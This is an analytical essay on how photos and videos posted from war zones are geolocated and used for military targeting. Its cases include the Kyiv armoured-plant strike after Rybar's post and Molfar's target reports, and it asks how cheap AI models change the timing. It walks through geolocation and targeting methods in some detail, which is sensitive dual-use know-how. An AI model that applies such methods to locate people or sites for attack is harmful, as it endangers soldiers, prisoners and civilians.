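# Photo geolocation from social media as a source for military targeting, and what cheap AI models change

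## How a photo is located and how armies use the result

Image geolocation is the practice of working out where someone took a photo or video from what it shows, without recorded coordinates. Journalists, human-rights researchers and hobbyists use it to check claims about wars, such as whether a strike happened where a ministry said it did, whether a clip is years old, or whose tanks crossed a border. Soldiers, bystanders and armies all post pictures from the front, and an army can use the same method to find a location to strike. The open questions are when a posted image helps someone carry out a strike, and whether AI models, some of which now propose a location from a single picture, make that easier.

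How useful social media photos are for military targeting, and how much cheap AI models change that, both depend on how much work it takes to locate a photo and how much further work it takes to use that location for a strike.

### Locating a video by hand

On 4 March 2022, eight days into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian Ministry of Defence posted a 38-second video on YouTube. According to the caption, the crew of an Inokhodets, a Russian drone also known as the Orion, had destroyed a command and observation post of the Aidar battalion, a Ukrainian volunteer unit, in the Donetsk region. *Struck by a Drone, Verified by Humans* describes how Jarvis and Taylor checked that claim, including the dead ends.

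Old footage recirculates constantly in wartime, so an investigator looks for the earliest copy before studying the picture. Jarvis and Taylor first ran frames from the video through reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online. Every copy they found was posted after the ministry's, so the video was probably new. The caption gave them a region, a unit and a weapon, all of which they treated as possibly misleading. The Aidar battalion, for instance, is named after a river in neighbouring Luhansk, so they kept Luhansk in the search.

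Next they listed the features in the video that should also be visible from above. The footage was grainy and monochrome, which ruled out most of the usual clues, so the list was short: a small river, narrower than a building, beside some distinctive houses; the river running up to a straight road; an odd pattern of what looked like dirt roads; and few buildings. The drone's display also had an arrow that kept the same direction relative to the ground. They guessed that it marked north, and drone operators on Twitter agreed. Knowing which way is north lets a searcher quickly rule out most candidate places.

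The compound stood beside a river, which narrowed the search across Donetsk and Luhansk. Jarvis and Taylor mapped the rivers in both regions, laid a grid over the area and followed the rivers in satellite imagery, with help from volunteers online. The layout matched at Starohnativka, a village in the Donetsk region that had been close to the front for years. Investigators compare a photo with what they call reference imagery, which can be satellite pictures, street-level pictures or earlier photos of the same spot. A match is convincing when the river, road and houses are all in the right positions relative to one another, since any one of them alone would fit hundreds of villages.

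Careful investigators then look for a second view. In *Geolocating White Phosphorus Plumes with Open Source Tools*, Baydoun examines a photo of a smoke plume over south Lebanon that shows few landmarks. The same photographer had filed several other frames within minutes, almost certainly from the same spot, so Baydoun uses the ones with more landmarks to place it. Jarvis and Taylor lacked a second view because street-level pictures of Ukraine were scarce, and one provider, Mapillary, had withdrawn its Ukrainian collection after consulting partners in the country. Instead, they laid the video over Starohnativka and checked that the arrow pointed north, which it did. This check is weaker than an independent photo because they had already relied on the arrow while searching, though a wrong guess about north should have shown up as a mismatch.

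Dating the video took at least as much effort as locating it. Jarvis and Taylor started with the widest date range they could defend, from the outbreak of war in the Donbas in 2014 to the day of the post, and narrowed it from both ends. Archived satellite pictures show no blast damage to the compound up to October 2020. They also show that the roof of one house was extended between August and October 2020. The longer roof appears in the video, so the video was filmed after the extension. Local posts and news reports mention shelling inside the village only from about 21 February 2022. Russian-backed forces held the village by 26 February, after which Russia had little reason to bomb it. Jarvis and Taylor settled on 24 or 25 February but rated their confidence in that date as low because the free satellite pictures were too coarse to show the damage, the sky had probably been cloudy, and they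 had no witness.

The investigators also came to doubt the ministry's account of the weapon. In Russian demonstration footage of the same drone, a missile either stays near the centre of the picture or curves towards the centre. In the Starohnativka video, the projectile flies in a straight line from the upper right corner. The drone may only have been watching while something else fired. The investigators could identify the compound that was hit, but they could not determine from the match who was inside.

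### Location data is something else

News reports often fail to distinguish image geolocation from location data, the coordinates that a device or app records automatically, such as a photo's geotag, a fitness log or the position records that advertisers buy. Czuperski, Herbst and colleagues (2015) separated the two in *Hiding in plain sight*, a study of Russian troops in eastern Ukraine for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They wrote that only a fraction of posted pictures carry a geotag, and that they located most of theirs by matching landmarks against satellite and street-level imagery. They also used some geotags, for example to find posts from the Russian side of the border. OODA Loop, a security news site, nonetheless gave geotags much of the credit in its summary of the study.

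Tags are scarce partly because most social media platforms strip the hidden data from a file before they show it. Jarvis and Taylor estimate that roughly 2 per cent of tweets have a geotag, and note that anyone can alter such data, on purpose or by accident. Tags can also be wrong. In 2014 a Russian soldier posted a picture from beside an army camp about two kilometres from the Ukrainian border. His Instagram tag put him in Ukraine, and a Reddit thread announced that the Russian regular army was entering the country. Czuperski and colleagues used the picture to place him on the Russian side.

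The difference between location data and what a picture shows matters for operational security, which means keeping an enemy from learning useful facts from one's own behaviour and publications. Switching off location services keeps location data out of a soldier's photos, but the skyline in a picture can still reveal where it was taken. Even a soldier who never posts pictures can give away a base by using a running app.

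### Where an image enters the targeting sequence

Geolocating a photo can reveal where its subject is and where the camera stood, and either location can interest an enemy. Baydoun warns readers never to publish a photographer's position in an active war zone, or the location of a civilian's house. Armies act on such a position in a fairly standard order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American targeting manual, lists the steps for targets that appear at short notice as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) adds "exploit" just before "assess".

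Finding a target means noticing that something may be worth attacking. A posted picture can reveal this at almost no cost, and the person who posts it often adds a helpful caption. Fixing a target means confirming what it is and establishing its position precisely enough for a weapon. Geolocation helps with the position, because a good match places the picture at a particular building, whose coordinates an army can measure from its own imagery. Confirming what the target is, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call positive identification, may need other sensors, because a picture of a man in uniform outside a school does not show what the school is now used for.

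Tracking means watching the target until the strike is over, so a single post helps little because it records one moment. If the watchers lose the target, they have to fix it again. In the "target" step, officers check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and decide whether to strike. After the strike, somebody has to find out what happened.

Battle-damage assessment means judging after a strike what the weapon hit, how badly, and whether to strike again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list open-source intelligence, which draws on material anyone can obtain, including by buying it, among the sources for this assessment. Military staffs write an initial report within one or two hours of receiving information, usually from a single source, and it covers little more than whether the weapon hit or missed. A fuller report follows within four to six hours.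 It combines sources, estimates whether the target can still function, and may recommend another attack. A daily report covers the wider system the target belongs to. Analysts grade their findings on physical damage as confirmed, probable or possible.

Commanders do not generally order a second strike on the initial report alone, but they may make an exception for a confirmed miss. A bystander's photo of an intact building beside a crater could therefore matter a good deal within the hour, and a photo of smashed machinery could contribute to the fuller report. Geolocation is also much easier at this stage because the attacker knows where it aimed and only has to check whether the photo matches that place, whereas Jarvis and Taylor had to search two regions. According to the manual, an enemy may disguise damage to make it look smaller or larger than it is, and a staged photo would be one way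 to do so.

### Why a place also needs a time

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort targets into fixed, transportable and mobile. They define dwell time as how long a target is expected to stay in one location, and they tell staffs to compare a target's timing with the age of the information about it. For a posted image, that comparison comes down to a simple inequality:

*delay before posting + time to notice the post + time to locate it + time to decide and strike < dwell time*

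A factory stays in place for decades, so even a photo that is years old can give the right location for a missile strike. A rocket launcher that fires and drives off may be gone before the person filming it has a signal to post the footage. An AI model mainly shortens the time needed to work out where a photo was taken, and perhaps the time needed to find the photo if someone uses the model to sift posts in bulk. This suggests it makes the least difference for factories, which a human analyst would locate in time anyway, and for launchers that leave too quickly for even a fast model to help. The gain should be largest for targets that stay put for some hours or days, such as a field camp or a convoy at rest, and for armies with more pictures than their analysts can process.

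A photo's date matters as well as its location, because a building's occupants can change. Ukrainian forces held Starohnativka on 24 February 2022, and Russian-backed forces held it two days later. A Russian officer who located the compound correctly but misdated the photo by three days could have bombed his own side.

### Two precedents from 2015

By mid-2015, the public had seen the method used both to expose an army and to strike one. Czuperski and colleagues tracked individual vehicles across the border by their marks to refute the Russian government's denials that its soldiers were fighting in Ukraine. One self-propelled howitzer appeared in a video from Rostov-on-Don, Russia, in July 2014 and in Al Jazeera footage from Novoazovsk, Ukraine, that September, with the same white blotch on the turret, discoloration and hand-painted rail marking.

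The investigators also tracked individual soldiers. Bato Dambayev, from a brigade based in Siberia, posted a picture of himself at a camp in Russia, and on 23 February 2015 he put up a new profile picture. The investigators placed the new picture at a checkpoint on the edge of Vuhlehirsk, a Ukrainian town near the battle of Debaltseve. He soon deleted it, but other users had saved copies. The Atlantic Council noted that Simon Ostrovsky, a reporter for Vice News, later retraced Dambayev's journey on the ground. The study came out in May, three months after the battle ended, and nobody has suggested that the picture helped anyone to shell the checkpoint.

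Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, described the other precedent on 1 June 2015. Airmen in Florida combing through social media had found a fighter of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Iraq and Syria, boasting about the group's command and control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The View From Langley* reports that the post was on Facebook and included a photo of the man in front of the headquarters. Air Force Times' *Air Force intel uses ISIS 'moron's' social media posts to target airstrikes* (2015) quotes Carlisle as saying that three guided bombs destroyed the building "about 22 hours later".

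The U.S. Air Force's *Gen. Carlisle speaks at AFA breakfast* (2015) confirms the date and occasion, but its caption lists only his broad themes and does not mention the strike, so the story rests on what reporters quoted. Carlisle did not explain how the airmen got from the photo to the bombs, saying only, "So they do some work." They may have matched the building against satellite imagery, read a geotag, or compared the post with intelligence they already held. In the same speech he said that initial reports identifying a potential enemy had been wrong about half the time, which suggests that the work had to include checking the identification.

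### Four levels of evidence

Carlisle's story and Dambayev's selfie are often told as examples of the same danger, and the evidence behind them is very different. Claims that a posted image led to a strike vary in how much of the chain between the two anyone has documented:

1. Someone could locate the image afterwards.
2. Someone did locate it before the strike.
3. The location reached the attacker.
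4. The attacker confirms using it, or other proof shows that it did.

Dambayev's picture, like a vast number of other war pictures, is at level 1 because it is not linked to a strike. Level 2 needs a dated record, such as a public post that gave the location before the explosion. Level 3 needs evidence that the armed forces received that particular location. Molfar, a Ukrainian company profiled for the American broadcaster PBS in *Ukrainian company uses social media, open source technology to counter Russian invasion* (Hewson, 2023), claims to draw actionable intelligence from Russian media, but that claim alone does not place a given strike at level 3. Carlisle's account is at level 4 because he spoke publicly for the air force that he credited with the strike. Even so, he was praising his airmen to a friendly audience, and he named neither the building nor the day.

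The most common mistake is to jump from level 1 to level 4 because the strike came soon after the post. Suppose people post pictures of a depot every day and the enemy hits it once a month. Every strike will fall within a day of a post, even if the attacker never looks at social media. The things that lead people to photograph a site, such as traffic, noise and earlier explosions, also attract drones and satellites. People also remember the posts that came before a strike better than the thousands that didn't.

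Both sides have reasons to attribute a strike to a social media photo, whether or not one was used. An attacker may credit a careless selfie to embarrass the enemy or protect an informant. A commander who has just lost a barracks may find it convenient to blame someone who posted a photo. An accusation by the side that was hit is therefore not enough by itself to raise a case to level 4.

A wrong location tag could sometimes show that an army used a photo to choose a target. In 2014, Instagram wrongly placed a Russian soldier at a spot in Ukraine. If someone had shelled that spot, and nothing else there was worth shelling, the strike would have been close to proof that they had relied on the tag.

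## The missile strike on a Kyiv repair factory, April 2022

On 14 April 2022 a pro-Russian Telegram channel published the coordinates of a workshop in Kyiv, worked out from television footage, and recommended firing missiles at it. Two days later a Russian missile destroyed the building. The post's date shows that the geolocation came before the strike. Dorjbayar, Mehta and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the case in *Killer Coordinates* for the Centre for Information Resilience, an organisation that maps and verifies incidents from the war.

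### From the broadcast to the strike

The footage came from a 7 April report by 1+1, a Ukrainian television channel. It showed workers refitting captured Russian armoured vehicles for Ukrainian troops, and the reporter described electricians replacing the Russian radios with Ukrainian ones. The crew filmed only inside the workshop, so viewers could not immediately tell where it was. Clips soon circulated on Reddit and on VKontakte, a Russian social network.

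The Telegram channel was Rybar (Russian for "fisherman"), which had more than half a million followers and whose authors were still anonymous. They wrote that they had analysed the 1+1 video in detail and traced it to the Kyiv armoured vehicle factory, and then to one workshop there. Their post showed screenshots from the video beside a map and a satellite picture of the building. They gave the coordinates and added that the place was "definitely worth sending several missiles to".

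The missile hit on the morning of 16 April. Russian military spokesman Igor Konashenkov said a precise long-range weapon had destroyed a production building of a tank factory in Kyiv. The city's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, reported one death and several people in hospital, but photographs on the Ukrainian news site gazeta.ua show at least three bodies in front of the building. On 5 May President Volodymyr Zelensky posthumously decorated five of the factory's employees, from which Dorjbayar and colleagues infer two further deaths.

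The investigators used satellite imagery and video to check what the missile had hit. The imagery shows the workshop almost completely destroyed and the buildings around it intact, so they think Russia used a precision weapon. They also compared a Telegram video of the wreckage with the 1+1 report and matched one armoured vehicle by its visible details. Workers could have moved that vehicle in the nine days between, so the match does not strictly prove that 1+1 filmed in the building that Russia bombed, but it makes any other place unlikely. The match also does not depend on anything Rybar published.

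### What gave the workshop away

Dorjbayar and colleagues could not establish how Rybar's authors had found the workshop, so they repeated the search to see whether public material was enough. The first clue was the 1+1 reporter's mention of factories that repair T-72 tanks. Ukraine has only a handful of these, and the important ones are in Kyiv, Zhytomyr, Lviv, Mykolaiv and Kharkiv. This narrowed the search to a few addresses before anyone looked at the walls in the footage. By comparison, Jarvis and Taylor had to follow the rivers of two whole regions to find where their drone video was filmed.

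After that, the pictures only had to show which plant it was. The investigators suggest comparing the footage with older photos of each plant, and say that wall colour, window size and ceiling height rule out all but the Kyiv Armoured Plant, which had repaired T-72s before the invasion. To find the workshop within the plant, they used satellite images on Google Earth, pointing to the white beams and width of one long building.

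They knew the answer when they started, which makes a search look shorter than it would be for someone who didn't. Even so, every step used material that anyone could open in a browser.

A week passed between the broadcast and Rybar's post. A faster search, with or without an AI model, could have saved at most that week. The gain would have been small because at least one of the vehicles from the broadcast was still in the factory when the missile hit.

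### Whether the army used the post

After the strike, Rybar reminded its readers that it had located the workshop on 14 April and called the workshop's destruction "probably the best confirmation" that its work was useful. The word "probably" suggests that the Defence Ministry had not told Rybar it used the coordinates, although Rybar might have had reason to keep quiet if it had. The boast rests only on the publicly visible fact that Rybar located the workshop before the strike.

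Dorjbayar and colleagues write in their summary that Rybar "supported a lethal, precision strike", but in the next paragraph they write that Russia has "potentially" used such footage to identify facilities. Their evidence supports the more cautious wording.

Russia would almost certainly have known about the plant without Rybar. It dates from 1935, and Henry Schlottmann, a former American military analyst consulted by the investigators, noted that it had produced more than 100 vehicles for Ukraine's army and National Guard in 2017 alone. Russian forces had also already struck a similar plant. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* cites media reports of 6 March that an attack had destroyed the Zhytomyr Armour Plant and killed three people.

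The date may also be explained by a wider series of Russian strikes on arms plants around Kyiv. The Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, sank on 14 April, the day of Rybar's post. *Russia Hits Kyiv Missile Factory After Moskva Flagship Sinks* (Rousseau, 2022) describes the overnight attack that followed on the Vizar plant near Kyiv, which makes the type of missile that Ukraine says it fired at the ship. Moscow then promised more attacks on the capital, and struck the Kyiv Armoured Plant next. *Russia hits Ukraine military sites in Kyiv, other cities in strikes* (Daily Sabah, 2022) reports that the Russian ministry said it had also targeted a military repair facility in Mykolaiv that day. On 17 April the ministry claimed to have hit an ammunition factory outside Kyiv, according to *Russia Says 'Destroyed' Military Factory Outside Kyiv* (The Moscow Times, 2022). Dorjbayar and colleagues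 do not connect any of these other strikes with a post. A planner working through a list of arms plants around the capital would have reached the Kyiv Armoured Plant fairly soon, regardless of what was shown on television.

The post can only have mattered for what it added to the plant's address, most obviously the choice of building. The missile destroyed the workshop that Rybar had marked and left the neighbouring buildings standing, which is the best evidence that somebody acted on the post. The strength of this evidence depends on what an attacker without the post would have aimed at. If five buildings at the plant looked equally worth a missile, such an attacker would have hit the marked one a fifth of the time, and the match multiplies the odds that planners used the post by five. If the big repair hall was the obvious choice from any satellite picture, the match is almost no evidence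 that planners used the post. The investigators do not discuss what stood in the other buildings.

On 5 June 2022, Russia fired four missiles at a railway repair plant in Kyiv and said it held T-72 tanks. The railway company invited journalists to see the plant, and Ukrinform's *Darnytskyi Car Repair Plant after Russia's missile strikes* (2022) reports wrecked workshops and no tanks. If that is right, Russia had incomplete information about such sites, and a public tip with pictures may have been more useful to its planners than the age and fame of the factory hit in April would suggest.

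The broadcast also showed that the plant was working on captured vehicles that week. A Russian officer could have learned this without geolocation, since so few plants do the work. Dorjbayar and colleagues argue that Russian intelligence might have missed the television report without Rybar. That is possible, but clips of the report were already circulating on a Russian social network.

Russia used a scarce precision missile on a building that Mart de Kruif, a retired Dutch lieutenant general, described to the investigators as a low-value target. He said the strike looked more like propaganda. The workshop could hold about ten vehicles, and Ukraine had captured at least 376 by then, so even a full workshop held less than 3 per cent of them. If de Kruif is right, a television report about captured Russian vehicles returning to the front with Ukrainian forces would explain the choice of target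 well. That would link the strike to the broadcast, but it would do little to show whether anyone needed Rybar's coordinates.

The investigators also suggest that Russia may have wanted to destroy a thermal camera made under an agreement with the French company Thales. The camera was in a captured fighting vehicle marked "V5" that appears in the 1+1 report. Their evidence for this motive is thin. Their summary counts the vehicle among those destroyed, but they later write that they could not determine whether it had left before the strike, and they conclude that the motive remains unclear.

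By the time of the investigation, Rybar had published more than 150 sets of coordinates, including those of bridges, railway stations and buildings where people collected aid. To judge whether the channel steers missiles, one would want to know how many of those places Russia later hit, and how often it hit similar places that the channel never listed. These counts would be more useful than guesses about motive, but the investigation doesn't give them. One destroyed workshop among more than 150 locations is weak evidence in a country under regular missile attack.

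### Rybar's links to the Russian state

Later reporting on the channel makes it easier to believe that its coordinates reached the army. In November 2022 the independent Russian outlet The Bell identified its founder as Mikhail Zvinchuk, a military translator who had worked in the Defence Ministry's press service. The Bell's *Unmasking Russia's influential pro-war 'Rybar' Telegram channel* adds that the channel had boasted that the army used its data for missile strikes. Zvinchuk then gave an interview under his own name. Citing that interview, Groom (2023) writes in *"Heroes of the Information Front"?*, an essay for the NATO Defense College, that Zvinchuk boasts of supplying target coordinates to the ministry and to the mercenary company Wagner.

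These boasts are general, and the man making them gains standing and advertising income from them. Nobody has published a message that passed on this particular workshop. A source also told The Bell that Rybar's creators had held talks with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and were expected to publish whatever the agency wanted. The Bell could not verify this. If it is true, some of Rybar's posts may have started with the state, and a post that comes before a strike could describe a target that planners had already picked. This explanation isn't needed in the Kyiv case, since the investigators' own search showed that the video was enough to find the building.

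For the post to have contributed to the strike, its information would also have had to reach the people who plan missile flights. The Moscow Times' *Investigation Names Russians Coordinating Deadly Ukraine Strikes* (2022) summarises an investigation by Bellingcat, The Insider and Der Spiegel into the Main Computation Center, a unit of the Russian General Staff. The investigation found at least 33 engineers there, divided into teams for sea-, air- and ground-launched cruise missiles. A message to that unit or the officers above it, dated before 16 April and giving the workshop's location, would raise the case to level 3. An order citing the post would raise it to level 4.

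Without either, the Kyiv strike is at level 2. Someone located the footage before the strike and published the location openly online, but it is unknown whether any Russian officer read it. Konashenkov named the target and the weapon in his statement but gave no source.

### How Ukraine's rules applied

On 3 March 2022, five weeks before the broadcast, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, barred journalists from publishing "descriptions, pictures and symbols that identify or could identify military facilities". Rybar's post showed that the pictures and commentary together could identify the plant, so on a literal reading the report broke the rule, though an editor might have thought that an indoor report complied. Whether footage "could identify" a site depends on who is watching, so editors have to guess what a stranger might work out by comparing a row of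 windows with photos from years earlier. As search tools improve, footage that would once have complied will start to break the rule.

Dorjbayar and colleagues write that one could fault 1+1 for broadcasting military footage without assessing the consequences. They record no comment from the channel and no official action against it, and they do not establish whether the army or the factory had approved the filming. Approval would matter because a camera crew does not normally get into a wartime tank workshop without permission. On 21 April a Ukrainian vlogger posted a video of the V5 vehicle with the background blurred. The investigators think this was possibly done to stop Russian analysts from locating the vehicle.

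Ukraine's other main rule for the press delays the publication of pictures from strike sites. In late March 2022 journalists and media organisations had called for an end to harassment of reporters and for clear rules on covering Russian shelling. The culture and defence ministries later agreed with them that reporters could work at a strike site immediately but would hold back their pictures for 12 hours at military sites and 3 hours at civilian ones. The Institute of Mass Information's *State bodies release video implying journalists are to blame for Russian strikes* (2025) sets out the terms. The 12-hour delay keeps the attacker from quickly using the pictures to assess damage. It would not have protected the workshop, which the crew filmed before any strike and which was in the same place nine days later. Ukraine also punishes civilians who post information useful to Russian forces.

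The argument over blame resumed in April 2025, when the Ukrainian General Staff and other state bodies released an animated video with the motto "One news story – one strike". In the video, a reporter films at a drone factory, Russian intelligence officers watch the report and send the coordinates to their general staff, and a missile hits the building. Oksana Romaniuk, director of the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian press-freedom group, called the narrative dangerous and false and said it stigmatised all journalists. Ihor Solovey, head of the government centre that produced the video, replied that it was based on a real case, which he did not name, where a news report had led to a missile strike that killed and wounded soldiers. The Kyiv factory does not fit his description, since the people Zelensky decorated were its employees rather than soldiers.

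## Ukrainian analysts who pass locations to the armed forces

Molfar, the best-known Ukrainian company doing work similar to Rybar's, says it sends its findings privately to the intelligence services, whereas Rybar published its coordinates. Molfar's cases are harder to check because Rybar's post has a public date, while a private report usually becomes known only after a strike, when the people who wrote it describe it to a journalist.

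Molfar formally started in 2019 and grew out of a group that checked the backgrounds of people and businesses for investors. Its chief executive, Artem Starosiek, studied metallurgy and got into the field through a summer job. In the interview *OSINT and countering the russian propaganda* (2023), he said the company had grown from 25–30 employees to about 60, and that staff often worked 12 to 14 hours a day early in the war.

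### The base in Donetsk

In the summer of 2022, Molfar's analysts searched for the base of the Pyatnashka brigade, a Russian-backed unit that Ukrainian media describe as mostly Abkhazian. Hewson, reporting for PBS, retraced their search. The brigade had posted a video of its anniversary party on Telegram. In it, Denis Pushilin, the head of the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk, congratulates the commander, who receives three civilian drones. The party took place in a workshop with distinctive garage doors.

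An interview in the local media placed the workshop in Donetsk and showed a white and grey building beside it, with makeshift wooden shelters in front of the building. Other clips showed a building with a spire, a blue and white hangar and some distant power lines. The analysts sketched the relative positions of these landmarks and compared the sketch with Google's maps and street-level pictures. Street signs in a video of a tank leaving the site led them to the east of the city.

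The street-level pictures dated from 2011, before the headquarters got its white and grey cladding. The analysts used the cladding to recognise the building from one clip to the next, but to find it in the older pictures they had to match the positions of the workshop, the spire, the hangar and the power lines.

Molfar said the search took about two and a half hours. It was short partly because the fighters had said they were in Donetsk, and partly because the analysts already had most of their leads when that period began.

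According to Hewson, the Pyatnashka battalion's base in Donetsk was in flames on 22 August 2022, a month after Molfar had passed a target report to Ukrainian intelligence. *Base of Russian-Abkhaz Battalion 'Pyatnashka' Burning in Donetsk* (Georgia Today, 2022) reported the fire that day. It quoted Serhiy Haidai, governor of the neighbouring Luhansk region, who claimed many dead and injured and joked that someone had smoked carelessly or that "stones" had fallen from the sky. *Blasts rock Russian-occupied Donetsk* (Mazurenko, 2022) cited Russian and local reports of detonations at an ammunition store in the city that morning, but it did not name the brigade and may describe a different site.

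Only Molfar's own account puts the case at level 3. Hewson could follow the match himself, but he quotes nobody from Ukrainian intelligence who received the report. According to Re: Russia's *War Data* (2023), the Security Service of Ukraine had not confirmed any partnership with Molfar by March 2023, probably for reasons of secrecy. Starosiek also had a motive for talking, since he told Hewson that his first goal in revealing his methods was to show Russians "that we are not afraid of them". Without the company's account, the evidence shows only that somebody could locate the base, which is level 1.

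Even if the report arrived, an army could have learned of a brigade headquarters in a large city in other ways during the month between the report and the strike. The search took about a third of 1 per cent as long as that month, so an AI model that found the base instantly would have saved an afternoon.

### Who was at the base

One of the clips that helped the analysts showed Ukrainian prisoners of war being fed as they sat at the wooden shelters. Hewson reports that Molfar did not know how many soldiers died in the strike, or whether any of the prisoners did.

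So the analysts had evidence of who was at the site as well as where it was. Hewson does not say whether the target report mentioned the prisoners. If it didn't, the officers received coordinates without the most important fact in the footage. If it did, that information was at least a month old by the time of the strike, and the prisoners might have moved. Matching buildings could not show whether they had, so somebody had to look again shortly before firing. Even then, a drone overhead would show prisoners in a yard but not in a cellar. It seems that nobody told Molfar the outcome, so its analysts had no way to learn whether they had missed something.

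Molfar has described its checks for civilians at two other sites. Its accounts mockingly cast Russian war correspondents as secret Ukrainian agents, so not every sentence is meant literally. Molfar's *Propagandists Solovyov and Makarenko call for HIMARS fire on ammunition depots* concerns videos from near Donetsk in July 2022. The analysts measured about 100 metres between the presumed depot and the nearest civilian buildings, and rated the risk to those buildings as medium. They rated the risk as low for a position about 360 metres from the nearest building. These distances help in judging the danger to neighbours, but they don't show who is inside the target.

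The other site was in Popasna, a ruined town in the Luhansk region that Russia captured in May 2022. Molfar's *Results of Ukrainian artillery adjustment by Russian Z-volunteer in Luhansk region* gives three pieces of evidence that no civilians remained: a soldier's remark on camera that only the military were there, a second video in which no civilians appear, and a news report that Russian forces had moved about 1,500 residents to another town. This is some evidence, but people in a shelled town live in basements, where a video shot from the street would not show them.

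In both accounts, Molfar says the army's own drones looked at the site before anyone fired. It says this is mainly because guided rockets are expensive, so the army wants to know that a particular building, or even a particular room, is a depot. If drones did watch each site for some time, then Molfar supplied possible targets and the army pinpointed and identified them. What the law requires of the officers who fire, and whether analysts who supply targets lose their protection as civilians, are separate questions.

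### From a post to a target report

Analysts spend most of their effort monitoring Russian channels, before they have a particular base to find. Molfar's employees and volunteers discard repetitive posts, sort the rest by sector of the front and try to locate any that show many soldiers in one place. Molfar's *Fact-checking of the attack on the Russian fascists base* describes one case. On 1 September 2022, a Russian war correspondent posted pictures of a concert for troops, some of them taken beside a chapel. The analysts identified the chapel by going through the churches in the occupied parts of two regions. When news came later of a strike on a mine in the same settlement, they already had a record that soldiers had been there.

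Molfar does not claim to have passed that location on. The case is at level 2 if Molfar filed the location as described, but there is no public record of the filing. Such coincidences will also be quite common with an archive like this, because a company that files every base it can find will have filed many that later burn.

Molfar told Hewson that as the war went on, its analysts turned to posts by soldiers and by the volunteers who bring them supplies, because the Russian Defence Ministry had restricted journalists' access to the front and to sensitive sites. Chatham House's *Open-source intelligence in Ukraine* (2022) describes how analysts can compare the bases that soldiers tag in their photos with reports from civilians nearby.

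Kyiv Post, retelling an article in The Times of London, describes Molfar analysts who pose as women on dating sites, using AI-generated profile pictures, and flirt with Russian soldiers until they send photos and videos. *The Growing Use of Scamming Techniques and Social Media on the Battlefield* (2023), from the Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research centre, also describes fake profiles of this kind. Here a cheap AI model helps analysts obtain a picture rather than locate one, by generating a face that reverse image search will not trace to a real person. A photo sent in a private chat also leaves no public post whose date outsiders could check, so cases that begin this way will rarely get past level 1 on public evidence.

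The armed forces also have their own analysts. In Frontliner's *Shadows, satellites and forums*, a sergeant who joined a Ukrainian drone regiment in April 2024 describes using the terrain, plants and structures in the background of leaked videos to locate Russian drone launches. His team uses AI-based search tools alongside ordinary search engines. It looks for at least three sources for each finding, and five where possible, to rule out coincidence and deception. This checking takes time, which faster matching does not reduce.

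### Two accounts written after the event

In October 2022, explosions hit a Russian training ground in the south of the Donetsk region. Molfar has given two conflicting accounts of its role.

Hewson's *A private company is using social media to track down Russian soldiers* (Foreign Policy, 2023), which Re: Russia summarises, describes how Molfar, a private company, identified a Russian base from a soldier's photo. On 12 October the soldier, Alexei Lebedev, posted a photo of himself on VKontakte, with his face covered by a balaclava but the location visible. Within hours a Molfar analyst found two more photos from the same place and identified the base. Molfar passed the result to Ukrainian intelligence, and explosions followed two days later. Lebedev survived and deleted the photo.

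Molfar's *Fact-checking of the attack on the training ground of Russian soldiers* describes an analysis done after the strike. The analysts read about the strike on Telegram on 14 October, located a picture of the smoke, and then searched for photos tagged nearby. They found Lebedev's picture and two from other soldiers, posted in 2021 and earlier in 2022. Molfar presented the exercise as a check on the news "for educational purposes".

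The case is at level 3, on Molfar's word, if the Foreign Policy version is right, and at level 1 if the website is right. The company may have hidden its role at first to protect its contacts, or exaggerated it later for a reporter. In both versions, the location tag under the photo led to the base. The image itself, which showed a tent and a man in a balaclava, would have given an analyst very little to match. The spot was not much of a secret, because a public map of military bases already marked it as a former brigade site.

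The second account concerns a fire that killed soldiers in a barracks in Crimea on 10 December 2022. Molfar writes that in late November an anonymous member of its online community sent a screenshot about volunteers collecting aid for Russian troops in a Crimean settlement. The analysts saved some posts and moved on. After the fire they returned to the lead, and one of them posed as a pro-Russian volunteer to get information, which the company calls a cynical lie that worked. They found pictures of priests handing out aid to at least 20 soldiers between two buildings, and used the buildings' colours and the trees to work out where the pictures were taken.

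This is level 1, and there may not have been a strike. Local news blamed careless handling of fire. ATESH, a partisan movement of Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars, said its people had helped set the fire and that at least nine soldiers had died. Molfar thought a long-range drone was more likely, but admitted that Ukraine officially had no weapon with that range. A heading in Molfar's article puts the number of victims at hundreds or possibly thousands, while the text further down estimates dozens. This discrepancy is a reason to discount the company's other claims of damage too.

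### Posts that others traced

Some of the tracing was done by people who did not want the site destroyed. In January 2023 Rob Lee, a military analyst and former US Marine, shared the story of a Russian volunteer who had posted pictures on VKontakte from a country club in the Kherson region, where he was with members of a special forces brigade. The volunteer had left location tagging on for some of the posts. Lee got the story from a Russian VKontakte page whose author was angry with soldiers who got others killed this way. Ukrainian forces destroyed the club on 20 December 2022. Task & Purpose's *Russian soldier gave away his position with geotagged social media posts* says it is unclear whether the posts led to the strike, so the case is at level 1. It again involves location data.

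The volunteer then posted a video of the ruins. The video may have been more useful to Ukraine for assessing the damage than his earlier posts were for finding the club, but nobody has reported that Ukrainian officers used it.

Another soldier's profile led journalists to a repair base. On 3 February 2023 a Telegram channel with ties to Wagner published a photo of a captured Ukrainian self-propelled gun as a "fresh trophy". *Propagandists of Wagner Group accidentally reveal repair base near Luhansk* (Petrenko, 2023) reports that journalists at Radio Liberty, the US-funded broadcaster, traced the photo to the profile of a soldier fighting in Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *RFE/RL* (2023) describes him as a 55-year-old from Omsk. His other pictures showed workshops full of Russian military equipment. The journalists matched these pictures to satellite images of an abandoned mine in Yuvileyne,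 near Luhansk.

Radio Liberty published the location about two weeks after the channel's post, so any Ukrainian officer could read it. But the mine was about 90 kilometres behind the front, too far for HIMARS, the American guided rocket system Ukraine was then using for such strikes. How quickly an image is posted, noticed and located makes no difference if no weapon can reach the place.

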